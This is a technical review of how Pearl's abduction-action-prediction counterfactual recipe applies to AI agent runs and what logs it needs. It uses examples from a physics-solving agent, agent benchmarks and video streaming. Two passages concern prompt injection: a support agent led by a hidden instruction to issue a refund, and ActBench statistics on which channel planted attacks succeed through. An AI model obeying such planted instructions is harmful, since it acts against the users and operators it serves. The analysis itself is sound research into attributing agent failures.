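# Counterfactual questions about an AI agent's decisions: abduction, action, prediction, and the logs they need

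## An agent run as a causal model, and the three-step recipe

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions. A counterfactual question about an agent is about how a single finished run would have turned out if the agent had made a different decision. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out a general procedure for answering such questions, with three steps that he named abduction, action and prediction. To apply it to an agent, we need a system of equations that describes the run, and a record of the run detailed enough to fill in what the equations leave unknown.

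Toscano, Chai and Karniadakis (2026) built an agent that solves problems in computational physics by picking a numerical method from a large tree of choices. In *GRAFT-ATHENA*, they ask what the outcome of a run would have been if the agent had "descended the alternative branch" at a fork in the tree. They conclude that Pearl's procedure gives this question a definite form for their system, but that their logs do not yet contain enough information to answer it.

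### The loop inside GRAFT-ATHENA

Some nodes of the tree require everything below them. For example, a simulation needs a mesh, a time-stepping scheme and a solver. At other nodes, which are the agent's decision points, it must pick one of several options, such as one optimizer from a list. A complete method is the full set of picks, m = (a₁, …, aₖ). Under rules drawn from software manuals and the research literature, some picks can force or forbid others.

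Toscano and colleagues gave the system a 1968 NASA report and had it simulate the air flow around the Apollo command module at ten times the speed of sound. At that speed, an ordinary solver can produce negative pressures at one point on the capsule's nose and crash. The agent chose a method that keeps pressure and density positive by construction. That choice ruled out adaptive mesh refinement, which refines the grid during the simulation, so the agent built a grid in advance that was fine where it expected the shock wave. The run succeeded on the first attempt. One counterfactual question about this run is whether it would also have succeeded with an ordinary solver and an adaptive grid.

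The system works in a loop. At step n it has some code, Sₙ, and picks a method, Aₙ. Then:

Sₙ₊₁ = I(Aₙ, Sₙ)

Oₙ = Exec(Sₙ₊₁)

Rₙ = R(Oₙ)

The implementation operator I turns the chosen method into edits to the code. Exec runs the edited code and returns observables such as the running time and the error of the solution. R converts the observables into a reward between 0 and 100. Teams of language-model agents do most of this work. One team proposes and criticises the method, a second writes and debugs the code, and a third scores the run and recommends corrections. After every attempt, including failed ones, the system stores the problem, the method, the observables and the reward.

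### From the loop to a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and a background term. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a package of four parts:

- a set U of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- a set V of endogenous variables, whose values the model computes;
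- a set F of functions, one for each endogenous variable, of the form vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the direct causes ("parents") of Vᵢ inside the model and uᵢ for its background terms;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the exogenous variables.

The functions are deterministic, so the value of U fixes the value of every variable in V, and all the model's uncertainty is in P(U). The arrow in the third item describes how Vᵢ gets its value, so it can't be reversed like an equation in algebra.

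GRAFT-ATHENA's loop nearly has this form already. Toscano and colleagues treat Exec as a structural function on condition that the problem, the code, the solver settings, the random seeds and the runtime environment all stay fixed. With the background terms written out, and with Π for the policy by which the agent chooses, one step of the loop becomes:

Aₙ = Π(Contextₙ, U₁)

Sₙ₊₁ = I(Aₙ, Sₙ, U₂)

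Oₙ = Exec(Sₙ₊₁, U₃)

Rₙ = R(Oₙ, U₄)

Contextₙ holds the problem statement, the current code and the history of earlier attempts. U₁ covers the random sampling that determines which of several possible options a language model picks. U₂ covers the same randomness in the team that writes the code, since two attempts to implement the same method may produce different programs. U₃ holds the solver's random seed and the state of the machine. The reward also needs a background term because, although a formula fixes the score for accuracy, language-model agents judge several of the other components.

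In this model, the tree of choices only describes the policy Π, by recording which picks constrain which others. Toscano and colleagues state that the causal process happens later, when the system turns the chosen method into code and executes it.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, applied the same translation to game-playing agents in small grid worlds. They started with probabilities for the next state of the world, the next observation, the agent's next memory state and its next action, and replaced each with a function that takes the random seed ω as an extra input. The action, for example, became aₜ = A(mₜ, ω), where mₜ is the agent's memory state. With ω fixed, the whole interaction is deterministic, and their simulator can rewind a run to any step, change something there and start a new branch from the same root. They remark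 that this form is natural for agents and environments that are programs. It is much less natural for patients or economies, because nobody can write the functions down.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, regardless of its usual causes. In the equations, this means replacing the line that computes X with X = x and leaving every other line unchanged. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists five such operations for a language-model agent that calls tools: resampling a step's action from the same model, forcing a particular action, replacing what a tool returned, editing the message history, and switching to a different model from some step onward. The paper's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, looks up the order, decides to refund, and then calls the refund tool. Forcing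 a refusal at the decision step is an intervention on one action variable.

Toscano and colleagues also use "intervention" more loosely, applying it to the agent's own pick Aₙ because the agent configures the solver rather than only observing it. This usage is fair if the model contains only the solver. Once the model covers the whole run, the context and U₁ cause the pick, so it is an endogenous variable. Someone then has to override the policy at that node to ask what would have happened under a different pick.

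### Three levels of question

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. It gives each level a name and a characteristic formula, and GRAFT-ATHENA gives an example of each level.

Association, P(y | x), is the probability of y among cases where one observes x. GRAFT-ATHENA uses association when it looks up the past problems most similar to a new one and raises the probability of the methods that earned high rewards on them. For the viscous Burgers equation, a standard test case in fluid dynamics, the three nearest past problems had similarity scores of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

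Intervention, P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y when somebody sets x. In a later study of the Burgers equation, the system designed a neural solver that represents the solution as a sum of waves. With 48 waves, the relative error was 1.1 × 10⁻³. The advising agents prescribed 96 waves and a finer grid to match, and with the rest of the method unchanged, the error fell to 6.6 × 10⁻⁶. A sweep then showed that the error fell exponentially with the number of waves. This is good evidence of how the change affects runs of this kind.

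A counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′), is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was x′ and Y was y′. In the same study, a counterfactual question is what error 96 waves would have produced in the first run, with the seed, code and machine that it had. The formula contains two incompatible values of X, one that happened and one that did not, and no formula at the lower levels can express that. The distinction matters when the luck of the run is about as large as the effect of the decision. Here it hardly matters in practice, because the improvement was more than a hundredfold, far larger than anything the luck of one run could contribute.

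The levels are ordered, so a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at higher levels. Pearl gives the example of a drug trial, where nobody can go back and withhold the drug from subjects who received it. A program is a more promising subject because it can be run again. But the second run can substitute for the first only if the background conditions are the same, so someone has to know what they were.

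*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a log format with one field for a causal claim's level and another for whether the evidence identifies the claim, meaning that the evidence allows only one answer.

### The recipe

Let M be a structural causal model, and let Mₓ be the same model after the surgery that replaces the equation for X by X = x. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, defines "Y would be y had X been x, in situation u" to mean that Mₓ yields Y = y when U = u. The standard notation for this value is Yₓ(u). If one knew u exactly, nothing more would be necessary. Usually one has only evidence e about the run, and the probability of the counterfactual then takes three steps:

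1. Abduction: use the evidence to update P(u) to P(u | e).
2. Action: replace the equation for X by X = x.
3. Prediction: compute the probability of Y = y in the changed model, with P(u | e) as the distribution of the background.

Pearl describes the steps in terms of time. The first step is to explain the past using the evidence, the second is to change history just enough to make the supposition true, and the third is to predict the future from there. He refers readers to his textbook *Causality* (2009) for the full theory and an illustration.

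The procedure dates from a 1994 conference paper, *Counterfactual Probabilities*, which went online in 2013 (Balke and Pearl, 2013). Balke and Pearl treat the "if" clause as an external action that forces the supposition to be true. They also require the background variables to keep the same values in the factual and the counterfactual world. The second requirement ties the imagined run to the real one. Without it, step 3 would describe some other run in which the agent happened to choose differently.

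Their example of abduction concerns a party that Ann and Bob both missed. Bob does what Ann does 90% of the time, whether she goes or stays at home, and the question is whether he would have come if she had. Suppose first that he departs from this pattern only when he is angry, and then does the opposite of what she does. An angry Bob would have come tonight because Ann did not, so his absence proves that he is not angry and would certainly have come with her. Now suppose instead that he sometimes misses parties because he is ill or has a paper to finish. His absence tonight does not rule that out, and the answer stays at 90%. The observed frequencies are the same in both cases, but the exceptions have different causes, so the same evidence leads to different conclusions about the background conditions.

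In general, Balke and Pearl compute the answer by adding up the probabilities of the background settings that fit the evidence and would produce the outcome in question after the change. They then divide the total by the probability of the evidence.

### A worked example

Let an agent choose between two numerical methods, A and B, and let the outcome be the running time T in minutes:

T = base(X) + U

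Here X is the method, base(A) = 40 and base(B) = 25. U stands for everything else that lengthens or shortens a run, such as the load on the machine, and it averages 0. In this run, the agent chose A and took 52 minutes. How long would it have taken with B?

Abduction solves 52 = 40 + U for the background, which gives U = 12. The background made this run 12 minutes slower than a typical run with A. Action replaces whatever equation led the agent to choose A with X = B. Prediction puts the recovered background into the changed model, which gives T = 25 + 12 = 37 minutes.

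Method B nevertheless averages 25 minutes. This average is E[T | do(X = B)], the answer to the interventional question, and it is the right figure for planning tomorrow's run. Now suppose the original run missed a 30-minute deadline, and an engineer wants to know whether the choice of method was to blame. The counterfactual answer is that B would also have missed the deadline, by 7 minutes, because of whatever slowed the machine that day. An engineer who relied on the average would wrongly conclude that B would have met it.

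The wording of the supposition also matters. "If the run used B after all, and the log is wrong about the method" means something different from "had the run used B". In the first case, we keep the 52 minutes as a fact and revise the explanation, which gives U = 27, while in the second we keep the explanation and give up the 52 minutes. Pearl illustrates this with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", since Kennedy is certainly dead, but few accept "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have".

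The log in this example determines U exactly, but a less detailed log might not. Suppose U is equally likely to be −12, −4, 4 or 12, and the log records only that the run took more than 42 minutes. The possible times with method A are 28, 36, 44 and 52 minutes, so U must be 4 or 12, each with probability one half. Method B would then have taken 29 or 37 minutes with equal probability, or 33 on average, so the engineer can no longer tell whether it would have met the 30-minute deadline.

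The answer depends on the equation even when the log is exact, because the record "method A, 52 minutes" fits three different explanations of the delay. The model above assumes that the disturbance adds the same number of minutes to either method, as a wait for a free processor would. If the machine was instead running everything slowly, a better equation is T = base(X) × U, with U averaging 1 so that the average times stay at 40 and 25 minutes. Abduction then gives U = 52/40 = 1.3, and the prediction for B is 32.5 minutes. If the agent instead spent the extra 12 minutes fixing a bug in its code for method A, the delay was a consequence of choosing A. It would not have occurred with B, so the best estimate for B is 25 minutes.

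### What GRAFT-ATHENA's logs leave out

GRAFT-ATHENA also stores a record close to this one. Toscano and colleagues describe how the three steps would work on their system. One would infer the exogenous state from the recorded trace, force the alternative branch at the chosen node of the tree, and evaluate Exec again under the inferred state. The stored tuples and each trial's history supply evidence for the first step, but Toscano and colleagues call them only the beginning of what abduction needs. They write that full identification would require logs of the proposal state (everything the proposing component drew on when it made its choice), the solver seeds, the implementation edits and other exogenous variables. Elsewhere they add the runtime environment and the branches the agent considered and rejected.

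Whether an item on this list is exogenous depends on which variables the model computes. In the equations above, the edits to the code are part of Sₙ₊₁, which the model computes. An analyst who has only the name of the method and the final running time must treat the edits as exogenous, together with the machine load, and so cannot separate the effect of the bug fix from that of the slow machine.

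Some passages in the logs resemble counterfactual reasoning. Before the Apollo simulation started, the planning agent wrote that too coarse a grid would either smear the shock or crash the solver at the nose of the capsule, and it chose the grid accordingly. Toscano and colleagues rightly decline to count this as a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. The agent was predicting what coarse grids do in such simulations, and there was not yet a run whose background could be inferred. They say the system works at the first two levels, drawing associations from memory and intervening through the loop, and they leave the third to later work with richer logs.

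## Why correlations and repeated experiments do not settle a single case

GRAFT-ATHENA stores every attempt it makes, so one could count how often each method has succeeded, and it can also run new trials. No amount of counting or trials can replace the three-step recipe. The counts depend on the circumstances in which the agent chose each method as well as on the method itself. Careful trials remove that problem, but they yield an average over many runs, and the same average can be consistent with opposite answers about a particular run.

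### Success rates in a log

The factors that influence an agent's choice often affect the outcome too. Toscano and colleagues' system tends to pick methods that did well on similar problems, so the type of problem influences both its choice of method and its chance of success. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder.

Suppose an agent has attempted 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. Method A solves 80% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones, and method B does slightly better on both, at 90% and 30%. The agent used A on 80 of the easy problems and 20 of the hard ones, and used B on the rest. The log then contains 68 successes in 100 attempts with A (64 easy, 4 hard) and 42 in 100 with B (18 easy, 24 hard). A looks much better because the agent mostly used it on easy problems.

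Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which the ranking also flips. Physicians prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this imaginary population only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. Of the patients who took it, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet 25% would survive if everyone had to take the drug, and 40% would survive if nobody took it.

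The same difficulty arises with real agents. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs on 300 pairs of tasks. Each pair consists of a harmless task and a version with an attack planted in something the agent will read. They asked whether successful attacks come through replies from online services or through local material such as files, stored memory and tool descriptions. Attacks succeeded in 9,199 runs, and in 84.9% of those the attack came through a service reply.

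That share of successes is about what one would expect if the channel made no difference, because 225 of the 266 task pairs that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could label (84.6%) carried the attack in a service reply. Attacks succeeded in 58% of the attacked runs with service replies and in 56% of those with local material, so the share does not show that service replies are the more dangerous channel.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp then adjusted for the type of unsafe behaviour and the method of attack. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.15, where 1 means no difference between the channels, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data provided little basis for this adjustment, because only one method of attack occurred with both channels, in 195 service pairs and 12 local ones. Every other method occurred with only one channel, so no statistical technique can separate its effect from the channel's. The tasks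 also differed in ways unrelated to the attacks, since agents failed 13.5% of the harmless service tasks and 8.8% of the harmless local ones.

A finer comparison included only runs where the analysis could identify when the agent first saw the attack. In those runs, 66% of attacks succeeded through the local channel and 58% through the service channel. But the analysis could identify that moment in 97% of the service runs and only 69% of the local ones, just below the 70% that the protocol required. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore declared the measurement impossible to evaluate. The channel may still matter a good deal, but finding out would require different data.

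### Judges that read a finished transcript

A common way to explain an agent's failure is to give the transcript to a language model and ask which step caused it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that the resulting label cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanies it. They cite a finding from MAST, a catalogue of 14 types of failure, that failures to verify results "appear frequently even in successful runs". A skipped check in a failed run may therefore be the cause, or it may be something the agent also does when it succeeds.

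Telling the judge to think counterfactually gives it no new evidence. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts Pearl's three steps into the judge's instructions. (The team estimates that an AI system, DeepScientist, did about 95% of the work.) The judge first infers a hidden reason for a suspicious action, such as a false assumption. It then names the action the agent should have taken, and predicts the next three to five turns and whether the task would have succeeded. The judge does all this in a single response and reports the earliest step whose correction it predicts would have rescued the run.

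Weng and colleagues tested the prompt on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labelled with its decisive step. On the 126 runs from automatically built teams, the judge found the labelled step 47.5% of the time, up from 16.7% with a plain prompt. On the 58 runs from a hand-built system, accuracy rose from 12.1% to 29.3%. Shah, who calls such judgments correlational and unreliable, puts the best accuracy on this benchmark at about 14%.

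The new prompt also numbers the steps of the transcript, and much of the improvement seems to come from this simple formatting change. Without the numbers, the new prompt's accuracy on the first set fell to 17.8%, close to the plain prompt's. With the numbers, accuracy was 41.1% without the abduction step and 40.3% without the prediction step. The causal instructions probably help, but it is hard to tell how much because the ablations do not include a plain prompt with numbered steps.

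The imagined turns are the judge's prediction of what would follow an action of that kind. Nobody puts the corrected action into the run, calls the tools again and observes the result. Weng and colleagues define abduction as picking the single most probable background state, so if two explanations are equally probable but lead to different outcomes, the judge picks one and its answer doesn't show the uncertainty. The accuracy figures measure agreement with the benchmark's labels, not whether the correction would have worked.

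A language model acting as a judge may know a lot about how the tools work, for example that a program cannot open a file that nobody saved. When this knowledge is correct and covers the case, the judge's counterfactual answer may be correct too, but nobody can confirm it from the transcript alone. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a debugging system for teams of agents, treats a diagnosis from the log as a hypothesis and tests it by executing the proposed change. *DoVer* also found that several changes could each repair the same failed task, so there may be no single decisive step for a judge to find.

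### What randomised choices identify

Randomisation removes confounding. If a coin toss decides which method the agent uses, the choice does not depend on the problem's difficulty or on any other circumstance, including those nobody recorded. In the equations for the run, the coin replaces the policy Π at that decision point. The success rate among runs with method A then estimates P(success | do(A)), the average result of choosing A.

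An analyst can sometimes get the same average without a new experiment. Suppose the agent in the earlier example picks its method at random, choosing A with probability 0.8 on easy problems and 0.2 on hard ones, and the log records these probabilities. The analyst can then weight each run by 1 divided by the probability of the choice the agent made:

- For A, the 64 easy successes count 1.25 times each and the 4 hard ones count 5 times each. This gives 80 + 20 = 100 successes on 200 problems, or 50%.
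- For B, the 18 easy successes count 5 times each and the 24 hard ones count 1.25 times each. This gives 90 + 30 = 120 successes on 200 problems, or 60%.

These are the rates that each method would achieve if the agent used it on all 200 problems, and B is now correctly ahead. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, use an equivalent formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | c, x) P(c)

Here c stands for the recorded causes of the choice, and the sum runs over all their values. For method A, the sum is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

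Reweighting works only if every option has some chance of being picked in every circumstance, because otherwise there are no runs to give extra weight to. The recorded probabilities must also match those the agent actually used to choose. In GRAFT-ATHENA, a critic reviews each proposed method before the system runs it, so the probabilities in the tree of choices may differ from those of the final choice.

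### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose now that methods A and B each succeed in half of all runs, and that the run's random seed determines whether a method works. Half of the seeds are "low" and half are "high". Here are two models of how the seed matters:

| Model | Method | Low seed | High seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | fails | succeeds |
| 1 | B | fails | succeeds |
| 2 | A | fails | succeeds |
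| 2 | B | succeeds | fails |

In both models, experiments give a 50% success rate for A and for B. More runs only make the two figures more precise. Each run uses one method with one seed, so it never shows what the other method would have done with that seed.

Suppose the agent used A and failed. In both models, the seed must have been low. In model 1, B would have failed too, so the probability that B would have succeeded is 0. In model 2, B would have succeeded, so the probability is 1. Mixtures of the two models also fit the experiments and give every value in between, so an engineer who knew every experimental average exactly still could not tell which probability is right.

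Bareinboim and colleagues present a similar pair of models for a patient who took a treatment and died. In both models, the treatment has no effect on the average survival rate, but without it this patient would still have died in one model and would have lived in the other.

Running both methods with the same seed would distinguish the two models, but it repeats the original background conditions, so it is not another independent trial.

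### Bounds from experiments

Experiments are more informative when the success rates differ. Suppose A succeeds in 30% of runs and B in 80%, and suppose again that A has failed. Every run falls into one of four groups, depending on whether both methods would succeed, only A, only B, or neither. Let s be the share of runs in which both would succeed.

If both A and B would succeed in a share s of runs, only B would succeed in a share 0.8 − s. Since A succeeds in 30% of runs, s is at most 0.3. Since 30% and 80% add up to 110%, the two sets of successes must overlap in at least 10% of runs, so s is at least 0.1. The share in which only B would succeed is therefore between 0.5 and 0.7. A fails in 70% of runs, so the probability that B would have succeeded where A failed is between 0.5/0.7, about 71%, and 0.7/0.7, or 100%.

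Tian and Pearl derive the general formula. If A succeeds with probability a and B with probability b, then:

max(0, b − a)/(1 − a) ≤ P(B would have succeeded | A was used and failed) ≤ min(b, 1 − a)/(1 − a)

They prove that narrowing these bounds requires further data or assumptions. With a = b = 0.5, the formula gives a range from 0 to 1, as in the two models above.

The formula assumes that the agent's choice was independent of the noise, the background conditions that decide whether each method would succeed. Tian and Pearl call this independence exogeneity. Randomising the choice guarantees it, but an agent's own choice may depend on the noise. Suppose the agent can tell when B is going to fail, and uses A only in those runs. Experiments with forced choices still give 30% and 80%. But whenever the agent uses A and fails, B would have failed as well, so the correct answer is 0, although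 the formula gives a minimum of 5/7.

Comparing the log with the experiments would expose this. In the log, B succeeds every time the agent chooses it, while in the experiments it succeeds only 80% of the time. Tian and Pearl also give bounds that combine both kinds of data and do not need the assumption. The upper bound is:

[P(success | do(B)) − P(agent chose B and succeeded)] / P(agent chose A and failed)

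In this example the agent chooses B in 80% of runs and always succeeds, so the numerator is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The bound therefore gives the correct answer. With only the experiments and no assumption about the choice, the answer could be anything from 0 to 1.

Knowing how the methods work can narrow the range further. Suppose B first tries A and then tries something else if A fails. B then succeeds in every run where A would, a condition Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. In that case s is exactly 0.3 and, if the choice was independent of the noise, the answer is 5/7. Monotonicity is hard to justify for two unrelated solvers, since each may fail on problems the other can handle.

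More detail about the run can also help. Mueller (2021), in a thesis supervised by Pearl, notes that the bounds are often too loose to be informative, and narrows them with a causal model and data on the characteristics of each case. For example, A and B might each succeed half the time overall, but A might succeed on 10% of smooth problems and 90% of problems with shock waves, while B does the reverse. If A fails on a smooth problem, the probability that B would have succeeded is at least 8/9. If A fails on a problem with shock waves, that probability could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

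Tian and Pearl point out that a complete description of a case would reduce the probability to 0 or 1. They are discussing lawsuits, where data on many features of the case are missing. A log of a computer program can come much closer to a complete description.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the problem shown by the pair of models above is typical. They compare a true model M* with every other structural causal model that has the same endogenous variables. A higher level of questions "collapses" to a lower level, relative to M*, if every such model that agrees with M* on all lower-level questions also agrees with it on all higher-level ones. For example, if the counterfactual level collapsed to the interventional level, perfect experiments would answer every counterfactual question.

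The causal hierarchy theorem states that the three levels remain distinct in almost every model that has no causal loops and has finitely many variables, each with finitely many values. The set of models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being in that set. The measure is the Lebesgue measure, the ordinary notion of volume, over an encoding that treats two models as the same if they agree on all counterfactual questions.

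The "almost" is needed only for the step from experiments to counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues show that the interventional level never collapses to the associational level. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also contains this result, along with a proof that the counterfactual level does collapse to the interventional level in some models. In the simplest such model, Y copies X without noise, so an experiment reveals what Y does in each individual run.

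Such exceptions matter for software, since engineers do not choose programs at random. A file-format converter that always produces the same output from the same input is one such exception, so testing it once on a given input shows what it would have done with that input in any run. An agent that samples its actions from a language model is different, because its result can depend on which actions it samples. Describing the run in less detail does not generally help. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to models whose variables summarise a more detailed system, as the name of a method summarises many lines of code.

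The theorem also covers only what data can establish without further assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it does not rule out causal inference, and much of the research in their field examines which assumptions make up for the missing information. Someone who knows the mechanisms completely can compute the counterfactual. In an agent run, many of the mechanisms are programs that one can read and execute.

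### When an average is enough

Averages are enough for many purposes, including planning the next run. If A and B both succeed half the time, neither is the better choice, whichever of the two models is true. Multi-armed bandits are algorithms that learn from repeated trials which action has the highest average reward, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) accordingly places them at the interventional level. Averages are also enough for comparing two versions of an agent before release, or for estimating how often a new safeguard will prevent a failure.

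Some sceptics doubt that counterfactual questions are meaningful. Bareinboim and colleagues list the statistician Philip Dawid among them, citing his 2000 paper. One objection is that nobody can observe the results of two incompatible choices in the same case, so it seems meaningless to assign them a joint probability. Tian and Pearl answer that a structural model defines both results from the same background conditions, so the probability of those conditions gives the joint probability. That joint probability may be wrong if the model is inaccurate.

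People need an answer about the single case when they want to explain or judge a past event. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists incident analysis, safety audits and liability as examples. The paper covers models that generate video of what a car's camera would record if the car drove differently. In one recorded drive, a red car comes out of a side street shortly after the moment of interest. A model that receives only the earlier video and the new driving action has no information about the red car, so it may generate a plausible future without it.

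Let H be the recording up to the decision, F⁺ the recording after it, a′ the alternative action, and Y the outcome. The model computes p(Y | H, a′), while the counterfactual is p(Yₐ′ | H, F⁺). Zhang and colleagues tested two such models in a driving simulator, where they could rerun the same world with a different action, and the models' predictions did not match the results. For an AI agent, F⁺ is the part of the trace after the decision point. It can contain evidence about the run's conditions that the agent did not have when it chose, such as signs of a slow server or a corrupted file.

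The medical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an inquiry asks whether a patient who died without the drug would have survived with it. Bareinboim and colleagues calculate that about 2% of such patients would have survived, whereas 25% of all patients would survive if everyone received the drug. The 25% figure overstates this patient's chance because the drug saves only patients with natural resistance, and almost all of those who died without it lacked that resistance.

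## Abduction: recovering the conditions of the original run

In the medical example, the patient's death without the drug was evidence that he lacked natural resistance. Abduction is this kind of inference, from what happened to the conditions behind it. For an agent run, it has to supply a value or a probability distribution for every exogenous variable that could affect the outcome after the changed decision.

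As *Transporting the Past* (2026) explains, abduction can give a single exogenous state if the record of the run is complete and no two states would produce the same record. Otherwise it gives a probability distribution over all the states that would have produced that record.

The variables that matter after the change may differ from those that mattered in the original run. In the equations for GRAFT-ATHENA, U₁ is the randomness behind the agent's pick. Forcing a different pick replaces that equation, so U₁ drops out of the calculation unless it also affects something else. Conditions that were irrelevant to the original run may also start to matter. Suppose method B needs a licence server that method A never contacts. B's result depends on whether the server was working. A run with A contains no evidence about that, so abduction can only return the server's usual reliability.

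Abduction can also use evidence recorded after the decision. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this evidence improves their predicted driving videos. They turned the recorded frames into coloured 3D points and moved the camera to where the car would have been. The video model then filled in only what the recording had not shown, such as the area behind a parked bus. On a scale where 0 corresponds to a video without the recorded event and 1 to the true counterfactual, average scores for two video models rose from 0.24–0.38 to 0.64–0.70 over 186 simulated cases.

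### Reading, recomputing and inferring

The easiest way to get an exogenous value, such as a solver's random seed or a server's error flag, is to read it from the log, if the log includes it. If it doesn't, the analyst may be able to recompute the value from other logged items. Otherwise, the analyst has to infer it from its effects, and the answer is usually a probability.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restores a simulated online shop, in which agents issue refunds and correct stock records, to its state just before an agent's mistake. Because every tool in the simulation is deterministic, it starts from the initial state and executes the recorded actions again up to that moment. It also checks that each observation matches the original byte for byte. The simulation engine *lepidoptera* (2026) needs even less information. Each simulated individual has its own random seed, and running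 the engine again with that seed regenerates all of the individual's random draws.

Recomputing saves storage, because a seed or a list of actions replaces a large state. It fails if the code has changed since the run or if the program did not control all of its inputs. Canale and Soulis guard against code changes by storing a fingerprint of each task's initial state and rejecting any task whose generator has changed. Comparing observations would expose many other failures. An inferred value cannot be checked this way, because the evidence that could test it was already used to infer it.

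*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) uses a small example to show why the noise value is useful. A retrieval step returns 0 or 1. A later tool call copies that value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise, and the outcome is the average of the two numbers. If the tool call copied a 1, changing the retrieval to 0 would lower the outcome from 1 to 0. If it reversed the value, the outcome is ½ whatever the retrieval returns, so the retrieval seems to have had no effect, as would a step with no connection to the outcome. Mahale requires the record to include the noise of the original run so that a reader can tell whether the tool call cancelled the retrieval's effect or the retrieval had no connection to the outcome.

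### A hidden fault

Suppose that a hidden fault, such as a corrupted cache, is present in 20% of runs. Method A succeeds in 10% of runs with the fault and 90% of runs without it. Method B succeeds in 40% of runs with the fault and 95% of runs without it. The agent used A and failed. Would it have succeeded with B?

Runs in which the fault is present and A fails make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of all runs. Runs in which A fails without the fault make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Given that A failed, the probability of the fault is therefore 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The prediction for B averages over both possibilities:

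0.69 × 0.40 + 0.31 × 0.95 ≈ 0.57

B succeeds in 84% of all runs. For a run in which A failed, the estimate drops to 57%, because the failure makes it more likely that the fault was present.

If the log contains a flag for the fault, the analyst does not need to average. The answer is 40% if the flag is on and 95% if it is off. Without the flag, an analyst can reasonably answer 57%, but that is not the right probability for either kind of run.

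The calculation assumes that, once the flag shows whether the fault was present, A's failure carries no further information about B. But A also fails in some runs without the fault, and whatever causes those failures might also affect B. Without this assumption, we can apply Tian and Pearl's bounds separately to runs with the fault and runs without it. B's chance of success is then between 33% and 44% if the flag is on, and between 50% and 100% if it is off. To narrow these ranges, the log would have to record the other causes of failure.

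The answer also depends on the fault's 20% rate, which has to come from runs where somebody checked for the fault. If the fault were present in only 5% of runs, its probability after A's failure would be 0.32, and B's chance of success would be 77%. Déletang and colleagues make the same point about inferring an agent's preferences. In their example, an agent prefers either red or green rewards, and seeing it pick up one red reward raises the probability that it prefers red to 0.9960. Calculating that figure requires knowledge of a population of similar agents, and they conclude that no meaningful counterfactual claim is possible without it.

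### Inferring network conditions from streaming logs

The hidden fault has two possible values, whereas in real systems the missing state is often a whole history. Bothra, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied such a case in *Veritas*. A video player downloads a film in short chunks, and an algorithm chooses the picture quality of each chunk according to how the network is performing. Bothra and colleagues wanted to know how a finished session would have gone with a different algorithm on the same network.

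The missing exogenous state is the bandwidth the network could have delivered at each moment. The log contains the size and download time of every chunk, but dividing size by time often underestimates that bandwidth. TCP, the protocol that carries the data, starts slowly and speeds up, so a small chunk can finish downloading before the connection reaches full speed. An algorithm that picks small chunks therefore makes the network look slower than it was.

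Veritas corrects for this using the state of the TCP connection at the start of each download, which is also easy to log. This state includes how much data the sender may transmit before waiting for a reply and how long the connection has been idle. A simple model of TCP uses it to predict the download speed each possible bandwidth would have produced, and Veritas compares the predictions with the observed speed.

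A single chunk may still be consistent with several bandwidths. Veritas narrows the choice with a hidden Markov model, which treats bandwidth as an unobserved quantity whose next value depends only on its current one. In the tests, bandwidth stayed constant for five seconds at a time and then could change by at most 0.5 megabits per second. A chunk that gives clear evidence of the bandwidth therefore also limits what it could have been for neighbouring chunks. Veritas draws five complete bandwidth histories from the resulting distribution and replays the session on each one with the new algorithm.

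Bothra and colleagues tested the method on emulated sessions, where they knew the true bandwidth but did not give it to Veritas. In one test, they asked what would have happened if the player had offered higher picture qualities. The usual approach, which treats observed download speed as bandwidth, predicted a median rebuffering ratio (the share of time the video stalls) of about 6.7%. The true ratio and the ratio Veritas predicted were both close to zero for most sessions.

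The five histories agreed closely where the original algorithm had downloaded large chunks. They diverged where it had downloaded small ones, as in the first two minutes of one session, because a range of bandwidths would have produced the same log. The method also assumes that the player's own downloads do not affect the available bandwidth and that the version of TCP stays the same. For each prediction, Bothra and colleagues report the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest of the five results. This range gives a rough idea of the uncertainty, but there is no guarantee of how often it contains the true value.

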